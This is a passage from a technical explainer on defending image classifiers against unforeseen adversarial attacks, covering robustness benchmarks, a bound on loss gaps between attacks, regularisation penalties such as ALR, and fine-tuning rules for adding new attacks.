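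In 2019 experiments on ImageNet-100, Kang and colleagues found that training a model against stronger versions of one attack can make it less robust to others. When they raised the l-infinity training limit from 4 to 32 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the model's normalised score against l-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Training against l2 attacks gave a higher best score on unforeseen attacks, 50.7.

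A 2023 revision, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, enlarged the suite to 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight of the 19 determine the main score, and the other eleven are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Defenders may not train on the attacks used for scoring.

The attacker uses PGD to search each attack's adjustable settings. Wood overlays concentric rings like wood grain. Glitch turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours separately in each bar. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the image, and Pixel averages the colours within blocks to make the image look coarser. The other four attacks used for scoring are JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor.

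The revised score is a plain mean of the eight accuracies, with no reference models. Some of the results, all in percent:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity (4/255) | Mean of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, l2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
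| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, l-infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, self-supervised | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. DINOv2 learned its features from a large collection of images without using labels.

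ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no l-infinity robustness, had nearly twice the mean accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks. A leaderboard that tested only l-infinity attacks would have ranked them in the opposite order. But a model with the higher mean can still fail completely under one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy under the JPEG attack, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is also zero. Even DINOv2's union accuracy can't exceed 14.2%, its accuracy under snow.

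Larger networks did better here. Among ConvNeXt-V2 models, the mean rose from 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters (trainable weights) to 19.1% with 198 million. Dai and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, but their networks trained on adversarial examples from a small collection of small images, where a large network could overfit to the known attack. The ConvNeXt models trained on far more varied photographs and never on an attack. A defender can't infer from either result how size would affect an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

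### CARBEN and RobustBench

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) tests composed attacks, which combine an l-infinity attack with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The search procedure, from *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), adjusts each change with projected gradient descent and also looks for the most damaging order to apply them in.

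CARBEN's results differ sharply from those on RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, which ranks more than 120 models but tests each kind of attack separately. One CIFAR-10 model in CARBEN's initial top three had 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17.37% under the five colour and rotation changes combined, and 4.88% when the attacker added the l-infinity attack. The top model had 41.92% under AutoAttack, but 70.33% and 21.70% under the two composed attacks. It had trained on composed attacks of this kind, so its lead isn't evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks.

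Hsiung and colleagues also re-ranked the ten best l-infinity models from RobustBench. The rank correlation with the AutoAttack ranking was 0.16 for the colour and rotation changes and 0.38 for the full set, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With only ten models, both figures are consistent with no relation or a fairly strong one.

Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's colour and rotation changes are much weaker than StAdv and ReColor. For instance, a hue change shifts every colour in the image by the same amount, while ReColor can shift different colours differently. They doubt that CARBEN scores reflect robustness to multiple attacks well, and point out that it tests a single attack strength. The objection about weakness holds for the individual changes but is less convincing for their combination, which cut one model's accuracy from 88.74% on clean images to 17.37%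 without any l-infinity attack. MultiRobustBench contains no composed attacks, so a model that is weak against them could still do well on it.

### Recent results on large vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes:

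- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks;
- objects inserted from other photographs;
- common corruptions such as noise and blur;
- changes of style, such as drawings of the same objects.

Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct images that the model gets wrong after the change. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average rate, at 10.3%, while ResNet-50 was close to 50%. Across all models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rate about 13.4 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in training images with a rate about 3.2 points lower. Because larger models tend to have more training data, Zimmerli and colleagues also separated the two factors, and found an effect of 12.5 points for size and only 0.5 for data. Data quality may matter more than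 these figures suggest, because DINOv2 did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many, less carefully selected images.

These results are weak evidence about a determined attacker. The attacks had no access to the model's gradients, and most applied preset or random changes without searching for the change that would hurt a particular model. The optimised attacks of ImageNet-UA do make such a search, and they cut the accuracy of a large DINOv2 model from 86.1% to 27.7%, a relative loss of about 68%. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that their trends still need to be tested on gradient-based attacks.

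Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the problem a defender faces. They trained three ResNet-50 networks for three more passes through ImageNet, with geometric masks placed on half of the images. The networks became more robust to masks of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in unfamiliar colours. An attacker could get around that update by changing the masks' colours, and a benchmark that tested only new shapes would have missed this weakness.

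### The missing benchmark for adaptation

All of these benchmarks score a fixed model. A defender can run one before and after an update and compare the results, but the scores don't reflect when each attack became known or how long the update took. If two defenders arrived at identical models, one after two hours and the other after two weeks, MultiRobustBench would give both the same ratios. With a grace period of seven days, only the faster defender could have met the strict limit on time. The leaderboard lists the share of attacks a model has trained on, but not their order. CARBEN deals with order, but only the order of changes within one image.

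In the 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues describe a basic test for CAR. Researchers would fix a sequence of attacks, reveal them to the defence one at a time, and measure accuracy before and after each update. They see two problems with it. A method may adapt more easily to one order than to another, so a single arbitrary sequence could favour it unfairly. The test also does not measure how long each update takes, although the purpose of CAR is to recover quickly.

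The order in which attacks are introduced could decide a comparison between methods. Suppose method A changes the weights very little at each update, while method B changes them a lot. If an l2-trained model is updated for l-infinity attacks first, A may do better, because both attacks alter pixel values in place and a small correction may be enough. If StAdv comes first, the model needs a larger change, so B may recover while A remains over the limit. A ranking based on either sequence alone would then be misleading.

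Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of attacks grows. Four attacks have 24 possible orders. If initial training uses the first attack in each order, a full test needs 24 initial runs and 72 updates (fewer if orders that begin the same way share models). MultiRobustBench's nine types have 362,880 orders. A benchmark could instead draw a few orders at random and report the average and worst results. Comparing running times would require running all methods on the same hardware or counting computing operations. The current MultiRobustBench site has a column for computation, in petaFLOPs, but none for the time between the discovery of an attack and a working update.

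Dai and colleagues invited others to build a standard benchmark for CAR. In 2025, they tested the first defence designed for the problem on attacks they chose and ordered themselves. That is reasonable for studying one method, but if every research group chooses its own attacks and order, CAR results will be as hard to compare as multiattack results were before 2023.

Such a benchmark would also run out of unforeseen attacks. ImageNet-UA works because defenders don't train on the attacks it scores them on, but a CAR defender trains on each attack as soon as it becomes known. After eight updates on the eight main attacks, that suite could no longer measure unforeseen robustness. The designers would have to hold back some attack types throughout, and these would need to be quite different from the revealed ones. Otherwise, a model trained on StAdv might do well on a held-back elastic attack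 merely because both bend the image.

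## Training the first model before any new attack appears

The first model a defender deploys is the only protection against a new attack until an update is ready, and the update starts from that model's weights. Dai and colleagues built their 2025 defence, continual robust training (CRT), around these two facts. CRT consists of adversarial training before deployment and a short fine-tuning each time a new attack becomes known, with a penalty added to the training loss in both stages.

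Using the penalty in the first stage alone can greatly improve accuracy under attacks the network has not trained on. Dai and colleagues trained a second version of the l2-trained CIFAR-10 network from the opening section, adding the penalty. Accuracy under l2 attack was almost unchanged, but accuracy under StAdv, which neither version had trained on, rose from 2.08% to 48.23%. Union accuracy across l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor rose from 1.24% to 31.27%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.74 percentage points.

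The hypothetical timeline in the section on error limits set a minimum union accuracy of 25% during a grace period. The model trained without the penalty would fall below that minimum as soon as StAdv appeared, while the model trained with it would still meet the minimum even if the defender learned of all three new attacks on the same day.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

The penalty comes from a theorem about the network's output scores, also called logits. The network computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Write $h(x)$ for the list of scores that image $x$ produces, and $C_j(x)$ for the altered images that attack $j$ may produce from it. The furthest that attack $j$ can move the scores is

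$$d_j(x)=\max_{x'\in C_j(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the network's average losses under two attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger. The theorem assumes that the loss always lies between 0 and $M_2$. It also assumes that the loss is Lipschitz with constant $M_1$, which means that moving the scores by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $M_1 r$. Draw $n$ images independently, and let $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ be the averages of $d_1$ and $d_2$ over them. Except with a chance of at most $\rho$, the gap between the losses obeys

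$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\ \le\ M_1\big(\bar d_1+\bar d_2\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) showed that the robustness of pretrained features constrains the robustness of any linear classifier built on them. The proof below adapts theirs from one attack to two.

1. Take one image $x$. Let $x'$ be the most damaging image that attack 1 can make from it, and $x''$ the most damaging one that attack 2 can make. By the Lipschitz assumption, the two losses differ by at most $M_1\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$.
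2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $h(x')$ to $h(x'')$ is no longer than a detour through the clean scores $h(x)$. It is therefore at most $\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x'')-h(x)\|_2$.
3. The most damaging image need not be the one that moves the scores furthest, but it can't move them further than the maximum. Replace the two distances with $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$.
4. Average over the $n$ images, and add an allowance for the difference between this sample and the whole population of images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, supplies the last term of the bound.

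Steps 2 and 3 can make the bound much larger than the gap it limits. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores (4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Attack 1 changes the scores to (3, 2, 0) and attack 2 to (4.5, 0.5, 0), and neither can move them further. These changes have lengths 1.41 and 0.71. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, $M_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound for this image is $\sqrt{2} \times (1.41 + 0.71) = 3.0$. The actual losses are 0.35 and 0.03, so the bound is more than nine times the true gap of 0.32. This happens even though step 2 adds no excess here, because the attacks push the scores in exactly opposite directions.

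The sampling term is small. With a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the published formula gives about 0.014. The correct value is about 0.027, because the difference between two such losses can range from −1 to 1, twice the width assumed in the proof. This error doesn't affect the method.

Dai and colleagues also bound the difference between the union loss over both attacks and the clean loss, using the same right-hand side. The smaller sampling term is correct in this bound as long as an attacker may leave an image unchanged, since the union loss then can't fall below the clean loss. This bound is closer to what a defender needs, because the limits in continual adaptive robustness apply to the union loss.

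### Limits of the theorem

Neither of the usual losses meets both assumptions. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz but has no fixed upper limit. Any particular network has a maximum loss, since pixel values are limited, but it may be so high that the sampling term becomes useless. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy is unbounded and point out that the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, is bounded. But the 0-1 loss isn't Lipschitz, because a tiny change in the scores can flip the label and raise the loss from 0 to 1.

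A ramp loss would repair the argument. It equals 1 when the correct class does not have the highest score, and falls linearly to 0 as that class's lead grows to a margin $\gamma$. It is bounded, its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{2}/\gamma$, and it is never lower than the 0-1 loss. The theorem would then bound the error under the new attack, but only for a network that scores the correct class well above the others under the known attack.

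A more serious problem for the first model is that the bound contains $d_2$, the distance for the undiscovered attack. The defender can reduce $d_1$ in training but can only hope that $d_2$ falls with it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) faced the same problem with an earlier bound in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They assumed that an increasing "expansion function" limits how much the unknown attack can move the network's features, given how much the known attack can. If such a function exists and is not too steep, training against the known attack helps against the unknown one. Whether it exists for a real pair such as l2 and StAdv has to be tested empirically.

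The 2022 bound also required the unknown attack space to contain the known one. That holds when the unknown attack is l2 with a larger limit, but not when it is StAdv, which can't produce most small l2 changes. The 2025 theorem doesn't have this requirement.

A network can also have a small gap but poor robustness to both attacks. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores has $d_1=d_2=0$ and therefore no gap, but its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. The penalty is therefore useful only alongside a loss that rewards correct labels.

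Dai and colleagues' check of the theorem illustrates this. They took a network trained on l2 attacks and fine-tuned it on l2 and StAdv for 25 passes through the training images, once with no penalty and once with each of two penalties. In all three runs, the difference between union loss and clean loss rose and fell with $d_1+d_2$, and both the difference and $d_1+d_2$ were lower with a penalty. Yet the difference grew in every run. With a penalty, it grew because the clean loss fell faster than the union loss, while without one, the clean loss fell and the union loss rose. The first outcome is good for a defender and the second is bad, but the difference alone does not show which occurred.

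The theorem has two further limits. It applies only to images that are independent of the network, which excludes the training images, where the penalty acts. A network could keep its scores steady around the training images but not around new ones. The theorem also compares two attacks on one fixed network, so it does not bound how much robustness a network loses when fine-tuning changes its weights. Dai and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

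### Four penalties on movement of the scores

Adversarial l2 regularization (ALR) adds the average of $d_1$ to the adversarial training loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{ALR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_1(x_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images and attack 1 is the known attack. The "l2" in the name refers to the distance between scores, so ALR works with any attack type. For StAdv, the trainer runs the usual search over pixel displacements but maximizes the change in scores instead of the loss. To save time, Dai and colleagues take one search step for the penalty and ten for the adversarial examples, so the penalty underestimates the true maximum.

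Variation regularization (VR), from the 2022 paper, compares two altered images with each other:

$$R_{\text{VR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{a,\,b\,\in\, C_1(x_i)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2$$

VR is always at least as large as ALR and at most twice as large. For example, if an attack can push the scores three units from their clean values in opposite directions, ALR is 3 and VR is 6. If it can push them in only one direction, both are 3.

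The two noise penalties do not search at all. They add random noise $\eta$ to the image and measure how far the scores move:

$$R_{\text{noise}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|h(x_i+\eta_i)-h(x_i)\|_2$$

Uniform regularization draws each noise value evenly from between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, while Gaussian regularization uses a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

By a rough count, ordinary adversarial training with ten search steps takes eleven forward and backward passes per update. ALR adds about three, VR about four and a noise penalty about two. ALR would therefore add about 27% to training time, but most of the measured increases are larger. On CIFAR-10, ALR lengthened training against l-infinity attacks by 48%, from 7.52 to 11.12 hours. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it added 57% to l-infinity training (1.70 to 2.67 hours) and 26% to l2 training (1.71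 to 2.15 hours). The published hours are not entirely reliable, because the CIFAR-10 network with 48.23% StAdv accuracy is listed twice with identical accuracies, once at 17.17 hours and once at 11.15. In either case, the extra training time comes before deployment, when no grace period is running.

ALR resembles TRADES, a widely used training method from 2019 that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. TRADES applies its classification loss to the clean image, whereas ALR is added to a loss on adversarial examples. TRADES measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between class probabilities, which barely change with the scores when the network is confident. If an attack moves the scores of a two-class network from (10, 0) to (20, 0), the KL divergence is below 0.001, but the distance that ALR penalises is 10. ALR is therefore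 closer to the theorem, but that doesn't show that it works better, and Dai and colleagues' experiments don't compare it with TRADES.

### What the penalties do for unforeseen attacks

To isolate the effect on the first model, Dai and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network on one attack and tested it on twelve: l2, l-infinity, StAdv, ReColor and the eight main ImageNet-UA attacks at medium strength. Eleven attacks were therefore unforeseen for each network. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover all twelve attacks.

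| Training attack and penalty | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | ReColor | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, none | 91.08 | 70.02 | 0.79 | 33.69 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| l2, VR (0.2) | 89.99 | 70.38 | 13.41 | 48.99 | 48.94 | 5.40 |
| l2, ALR (0.5) | 89.57 | 70.29 | 17.44 | 51.04 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| l2, uniform (5) | 88.34 | 66.66 | 26.22 | 60.22 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| l2, Gaussian (0.5) | 86.89 | 68.19 | 16.54 | 58.32 | 49.33 | 4.18 |
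| l-infinity, none | 85.53 | 50.98 | 6.34 | 56.27 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
| l-infinity, VR (0.2) | 82.58 | 51.53 | 18.98 | 62.12 | 50.50 | 5.08 |
| l-infinity, ALR (0.5) | 83.18 | 51.47 | 19.50 | 61.02 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
| l-infinity, uniform (5) | 78.04 | 40.59 | 42.25 | 70.00 | 51.63 | 8.36 |
| l-infinity, Gaussian (0.5) | 80.65 | 46.12 | 34.57 | 70.49 | 52.06 | 6.28 |

The numbers in brackets are penalty strengths. They aren't comparable between penalties.

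With l2 training, ALR raised StAdv accuracy from 0.79% to 17.44% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.51 points. Gains on StAdv, ReColor and Pixel account for about three quarters of the rise in average accuracy, while accuracy under Gabor, Glitch and Kaleidoscope fell by about one point each. An l2-trained network has little protection against StAdv and ReColor, so it is encouraging that steadier scores inside the l2 ball helped against them.

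Union accuracy is still only 5.94%, so an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks fools the network on about 94% of images. The penalties can keep a model within a looser limit when one or two new attacks appear, but none of these networks could withstand all twelve.

At the strengths in the table, uniform noise gave higher StAdv accuracy than ALR with both training attacks, while Gaussian noise did so only with l-infinity training. Noise also takes less compute than ALR, but both kinds reduced accuracy under the known attack. Suppose the strict limit is 50% error under l-infinity attack. Plain adversarial training (50.98% accuracy) and ALR (51.47%) meet it, but the network with uniform noise (40.59%) would break it as soon as it was deployed, even if no new attack ever appeared.

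### How strong to make the penalty

For the l2-trained networks, a stronger penalty gave more robustness to StAdv and to the twelve attacks together:

| Penalty | Strength | Clean | l2 | StAdv | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.08 | 70.02 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| ALR | 0.1 | 90.40 | 69.70 | 2.27 | 0.74 |
| ALR | 0.2 | 89.49 | 70.49 | 4.29 | 1.78 |
| ALR | 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 17.44 | 5.94 |
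| Uniform | 1 | 90.40 | 70.22 | 6.17 | 2.48 |
| Uniform | 2 | 89.45 | 69.44 | 12.15 | 3.21 |
| Uniform | 5 | 88.34 | 66.66 | 26.22 | 6.23 |

A weak ALR penalty has little effect. Between strengths 0.1 and 0.5, StAdv accuracy rose almost eightfold while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The network with 48.23% StAdv accuracy used a strength of 1 and had a clean accuracy of 89.43%. Dai and colleagues report no results for a stronger penalty on the scores, so the best strength may be higher. The jump from 17.44% to 48.23% is large and should be treated with caution, because the tables give one result per setting and no spread across repeated runs.

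The amount of noise has a similar effect. With the strength of the Gaussian penalty fixed at 5, raising $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increased StAdv accuracy from 7.25% to 31.82% and cut l2 accuracy from 69.62% to 64.88%. The results for uniform noise seem to contain a mistake, because the row for $\sigma=2$, supposedly an l2-trained network, is almost identical to the row in another table for an l-infinity-trained one.

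Dai and colleagues also applied ALR to the network's features, the values just before the final layer. The theorem extends to features if one multiplies the distances by a factor that depends on the final layer's weights. With ALR applied to features at strength 5, the l2-trained network had a clean accuracy of 83.70% and a union accuracy of 20.16% across four attacks, both well below the results of applying it to the scores at strength 1. The two strengths are hard to compare, but Dai and colleagues found that applying ALR to features generally reduced clean accuracy more than applying it to scores.

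The benefit also depends on the images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ALR had strength 1 for the l2-trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.5 for the others:

| Images and training attack | Clean, without and with ALR | StAdv, without and with | Union of four attacks, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 91.17 → 89.43 | 2.08 → 48.23 | 1.24 → 31.27 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 85.93 → 83.18 | 14.87 → 34.78 | 11.90 → 29.87 |
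| ImageNette, l2 | 90.22 → 89.76 | 10.65 → 28.23 | 3.16 → 18.01 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 67.75 → 63.53 | 4.21 → 6.16 | 2.34 → 4.37 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 60.95 → 55.36 | 9.92 → 11.25 | 7.45 → 8.62 |

On CIFAR-100, ALR lowered clean accuracy by four to six points and raised union accuracy by at most about two, a tradeoff few operators would accept. CIFAR-100 is the harder task, and a network that already separates the classes poorly may be less able to keep its scores steady. The CIFAR-10 gains may therefore not carry over to classifiers with many classes.

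### Which attack to train on first

A defender who knows several attacks at the outset has to choose which to train on, or pay for training on all of them. Dai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with each of the twelve attacks as the only training attack. Here are the results without ALR and with ALR at strength 0.5:

| Training attack | Clean, without ALR | Average of twelve, without and with | Union of twelve, without and with |
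|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 85.53 | 48.66 → 50.02 | 1.31 → 5.52 |
| l2 | 91.08 | 44.25 → 48.92 | 0.10 → 5.94 |
| JPEG | 90.26 | 42.30 → 46.58 | 0.09 → 3.39 |
| ReColor | 93.61 | 38.66 → 42.05 | 0.00 → 2.27 |
| StAdv | 87.12 | 34.24 → 34.11 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Elastic | 94.06 | 29.33 → 35.73 | 0.01 → 0.08 |
| Pixel | 94.76 | 27.48 → 29.64 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Kaleidoscope | 96.03 | 21.51 → 36.34 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
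| Glitch | 93.26 | 20.90 → 30.43 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Snow | 95.89 | 20.83 → 24.10 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Wood | 93.57 | 19.36 → 25.93 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Gabor | 94.08 | 16.58 → 28.62 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The choice of training attack matters more than the ALR penalty. A network trained on l2 attacks without ALR had a higher average accuracy than any network trained on one of the synthetic effects with ALR. The averages for the synthetic-effect networks are also inflated, since each includes accuracy under the training attack. The network trained on Kaleidoscope without ALR had 91.97% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, which contributes more than a third of its 21.51% average.

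The l2, l-infinity and JPEG attacks let the attacker make many different small changes anywhere in the image, which may be why training on them transfers best. Kaleidoscope and Wood each have a recognisable pattern, which a network can learn to ignore without becoming robust to other attacks. ALR partly made up for this. For example, it raised the Kaleidoscope-trained network's accuracy under ReColor from 0.80% to 63.33%, but left its accuracy under l2 at 0.09%.

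ALR did not help the StAdv-trained network, but uniform noise helped it a lot. At strength 2, noise raised the network's average from 34.24% to 47.25% and its l2 accuracy from 5.48% to 38.42%. It even raised accuracy under StAdv, from 56.22% to 71.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 82.80%. This is probably because ALR uses only changes the training attack can make, so with StAdv it never includes changes to pixel values in place, which random noise does. Noise is therefore worth considering first when the initial attack is spatial.

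These results do not show which attack is generally best to train against first. Dai and colleagues suggest choosing the one most representative of the attacks the defender expects, but they consider measuring representativeness an open problem.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender can train on a much broader attack space instead of penalising movement of the scores. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which is ordinary adversarial training with their LPIPS attack. This attack can make small changes to pixel values as well as slight warps and colour shifts. The trained networks showed robustness to l2, l-infinity, spatial and recolouring attacks, none of which appeared in training.

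In 2022, Dai and colleagues disputed whether these attacks were truly unforeseen, because the LPIPS attack was the strongest in the evaluation and its space contained a large portion of the others. They count an attack as unforeseen only if it can do everything the training attack can and more. The distinction matters for predicting how a model will handle the next attack, though not for a defender who faces one of the tested attacks and gets the same protection either way. Good results inside the LPIPS space are weak evidence of robustness to snow or coloured polygons, which an attacker can make plainly visible and which may lie far outside that space.

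Dai and colleagues found that adding variation regularization to perceptual training improved accuracy under LPIPS-based attacks by 21% and gave the best results then known on the union of l2, l-infinity, StAdv and ReColor. But the two perceptually trained networks that led MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking had clean accuracies of only about 72%, compared with 89.43% for the ALR network. A model that mislabels more than a quarter of ordinary images would be unusable for many operators, however robust it is to attacks. The networks differ in other ways too, so perceptual training may not account for the whole gap, and the 2025 experiments did not include it.

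### The first model as a starting point

Dai and colleagues tested whether the benefit of the penalties lasts beyond the first update. They trained first models on ImageNette with and without a penalty, then fine-tuned them all without a penalty on a new attack. In most of the 144 combinations of first and new attack, the models first trained with a penalty had higher union accuracy over the two attacks after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that this is because these models already have some accuracy under the new attack, so fine-tuning has less to correct.

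ALR and VR gave this benefit more consistently than noise did. Both also left clean accuracy after fine-tuning roughly unchanged for most combinations, although ALR lowered it when the first attack was StAdv. Uniform noise raised clean accuracy for several first attacks, including StAdv, ReColor and Elastic. A defender does not have to keep the first model's penalty for the updates, and has good reason to drop noise, because noise during fine-tuning generally reduced robustness.

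## Fine-tuning the model on the new attack

When a new attack becomes known, the defender can start from the deployed model's weights and continue adversarial training for a short time with the new attack included. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, showed how short this can be. Three passes through the training images on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, made models trained against one attack type robust to three. An update has five steps:

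1. Implement the new attack so that it can run on every training batch.
2. Fix its strength.
3. Choose a rule for which attacks to run on each batch.
4. Fine-tune for a few epochs (passes through the training images).
5. Test the model after each epoch and keep the best version, called a checkpoint.

### Turning the new attack into a training attack

An attack can run for hundreds of steps on a single image, but during training it has to run on every image in every epoch. Dai and colleagues use 10 steps in training, and 20 when they test StAdv and ReColor. For attacks other than l2 and l-infinity, they set the step size to one eighth of the largest allowed change, so 10 steps can reach that limit from the clean image.

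Fine-tuning takes longer on some attacks because their attack spaces are harder to search. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 5 steps for l-infinity attacks and 15 for l1, and an epoch took about 6 hours with l-infinity and 20 with l1. A defender with a short grace period should measure how long training with the new attack takes before deciding how many epochs to run.

The attack strengths used in training should cover those an attacker is likely to use, as long as a person would still give the altered image its original label. Dai and colleagues mostly take their strength limits from the papers that introduced the attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the limits of 18 attacks until the original model classifies between 20% and 60% of images correctly under most of them. This makes the attacks similarly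 difficult, which is convenient in an experiment. But a defender who weakened a real attack because the model did badly under it would be training against an easier attack than the one the attacker uses.

### Choosing the attacks for each batch

Here $K$ is the set of known attacks, $n$ is their number, and $\ell_P(x)$ is the loss on the image that attack $P$ produces from $x$. The common rules differ in the loss they minimise and the number of searches they need.

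| Rule | Training loss for image $x$ | Searches per batch |
|---|---|---|
| New attack only | $\ell_{P_{\text{new}}}(x)$ | 1 |
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{P\in K}\ell_P(x)$ | $n$ |
| Worst attack per image | $\max_{P\in K}\ell_P(x)$ | $n$ |
| Random | $\ell_P(x)$, drawing $P$ with probability $1/n$ | 1 |
| Proportional to error | $\ell_P(x)$, drawing $P$ with probability $e_P/\sum_{Q\in K}e_Q$ | 1 |

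In the last row, $e_P$ is the model's recent error under attack $P$.

Training on the new attack alone, with no replay of earlier attacks, takes little compute, but it lowered l2 accuracy by about 24 points for the l2-trained model from the opening section. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an l-infinity-trained network on one attack after another, for three epochs each. The resulting changes in accuracy, summed across all attacks, came to a net loss.

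Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed the average and worst-attack rules in 2019. The worst-attack rule most closely matches union accuracy because it trains on the most effective attack on each image. In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ten epochs with the worst-attack rule took 4.0 hours with two known attacks and 8.5 hours with four. Sampling attacks in proportion to error took between 2.3 and 2.4 hours throughout.

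Random choice and the average rule have the same objective, since both give each attack an average weight of $1/n$ in the training updates. Random choice makes individual updates noisier but needs only one search per batch, so it should give similar results with a fraction of the computation. The experiments below confirm this.

Croce and Hein's rule samples attacks in proportion to the model's current error under each, so the attacks it handles worst get more batches. Suppose the errors are 30% under l2, 90% under StAdv and 60% under l-infinity. Dividing each error by their sum, 180%, gives sampling probabilities of one sixth, one half and one third. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 391 batches of 128, so an epoch would contain about 65 l2 batches, 196 StAdv batches and 130 l-infinity batches. If training then cuts the StAdv error to 45% and the other errors stay the same, the probabilities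 become 22%, 33% and 44%.

The trainer measures each attack's error only on batches that already use that attack, so the estimates need no extra searches. But the rule picks one attack for a whole batch, while the worst-attack rule can choose StAdv for one image and l2 for the next.

### Croce and Hein's experiments

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), samples only l1 and l-infinity attacks, although it also aims for l2 robustness. The reason comes from linear classifiers, which give one label to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If such a classifier labels all points in two sets correctly, it also labels every mixture of those points correctly. With an l1 limit of 12 and an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the mixtures include every l2 change up to a length of about 0.62, more than the usual limit of 0.5. Without the mixtures, the two sets cover l2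 changes only up to about 0.22.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the argument held up well in practice. Croce and Hein took a ResNet-18 trained on l-infinity attacks and fine-tuned it for three epochs under each rule. The accuracies are percentages, averaged over five runs:

| Rule | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
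| Random, three attacks | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Average | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Worst attack per image | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| Worst attack at each search step | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

The rule in the fifth row tries an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity step at every point of the search and keeps the most damaging one. E-AT matched the worst-attack rule's union accuracy in about a third of the time. It also reached 68.1% accuracy against l2 attacks without training on any l2 examples.

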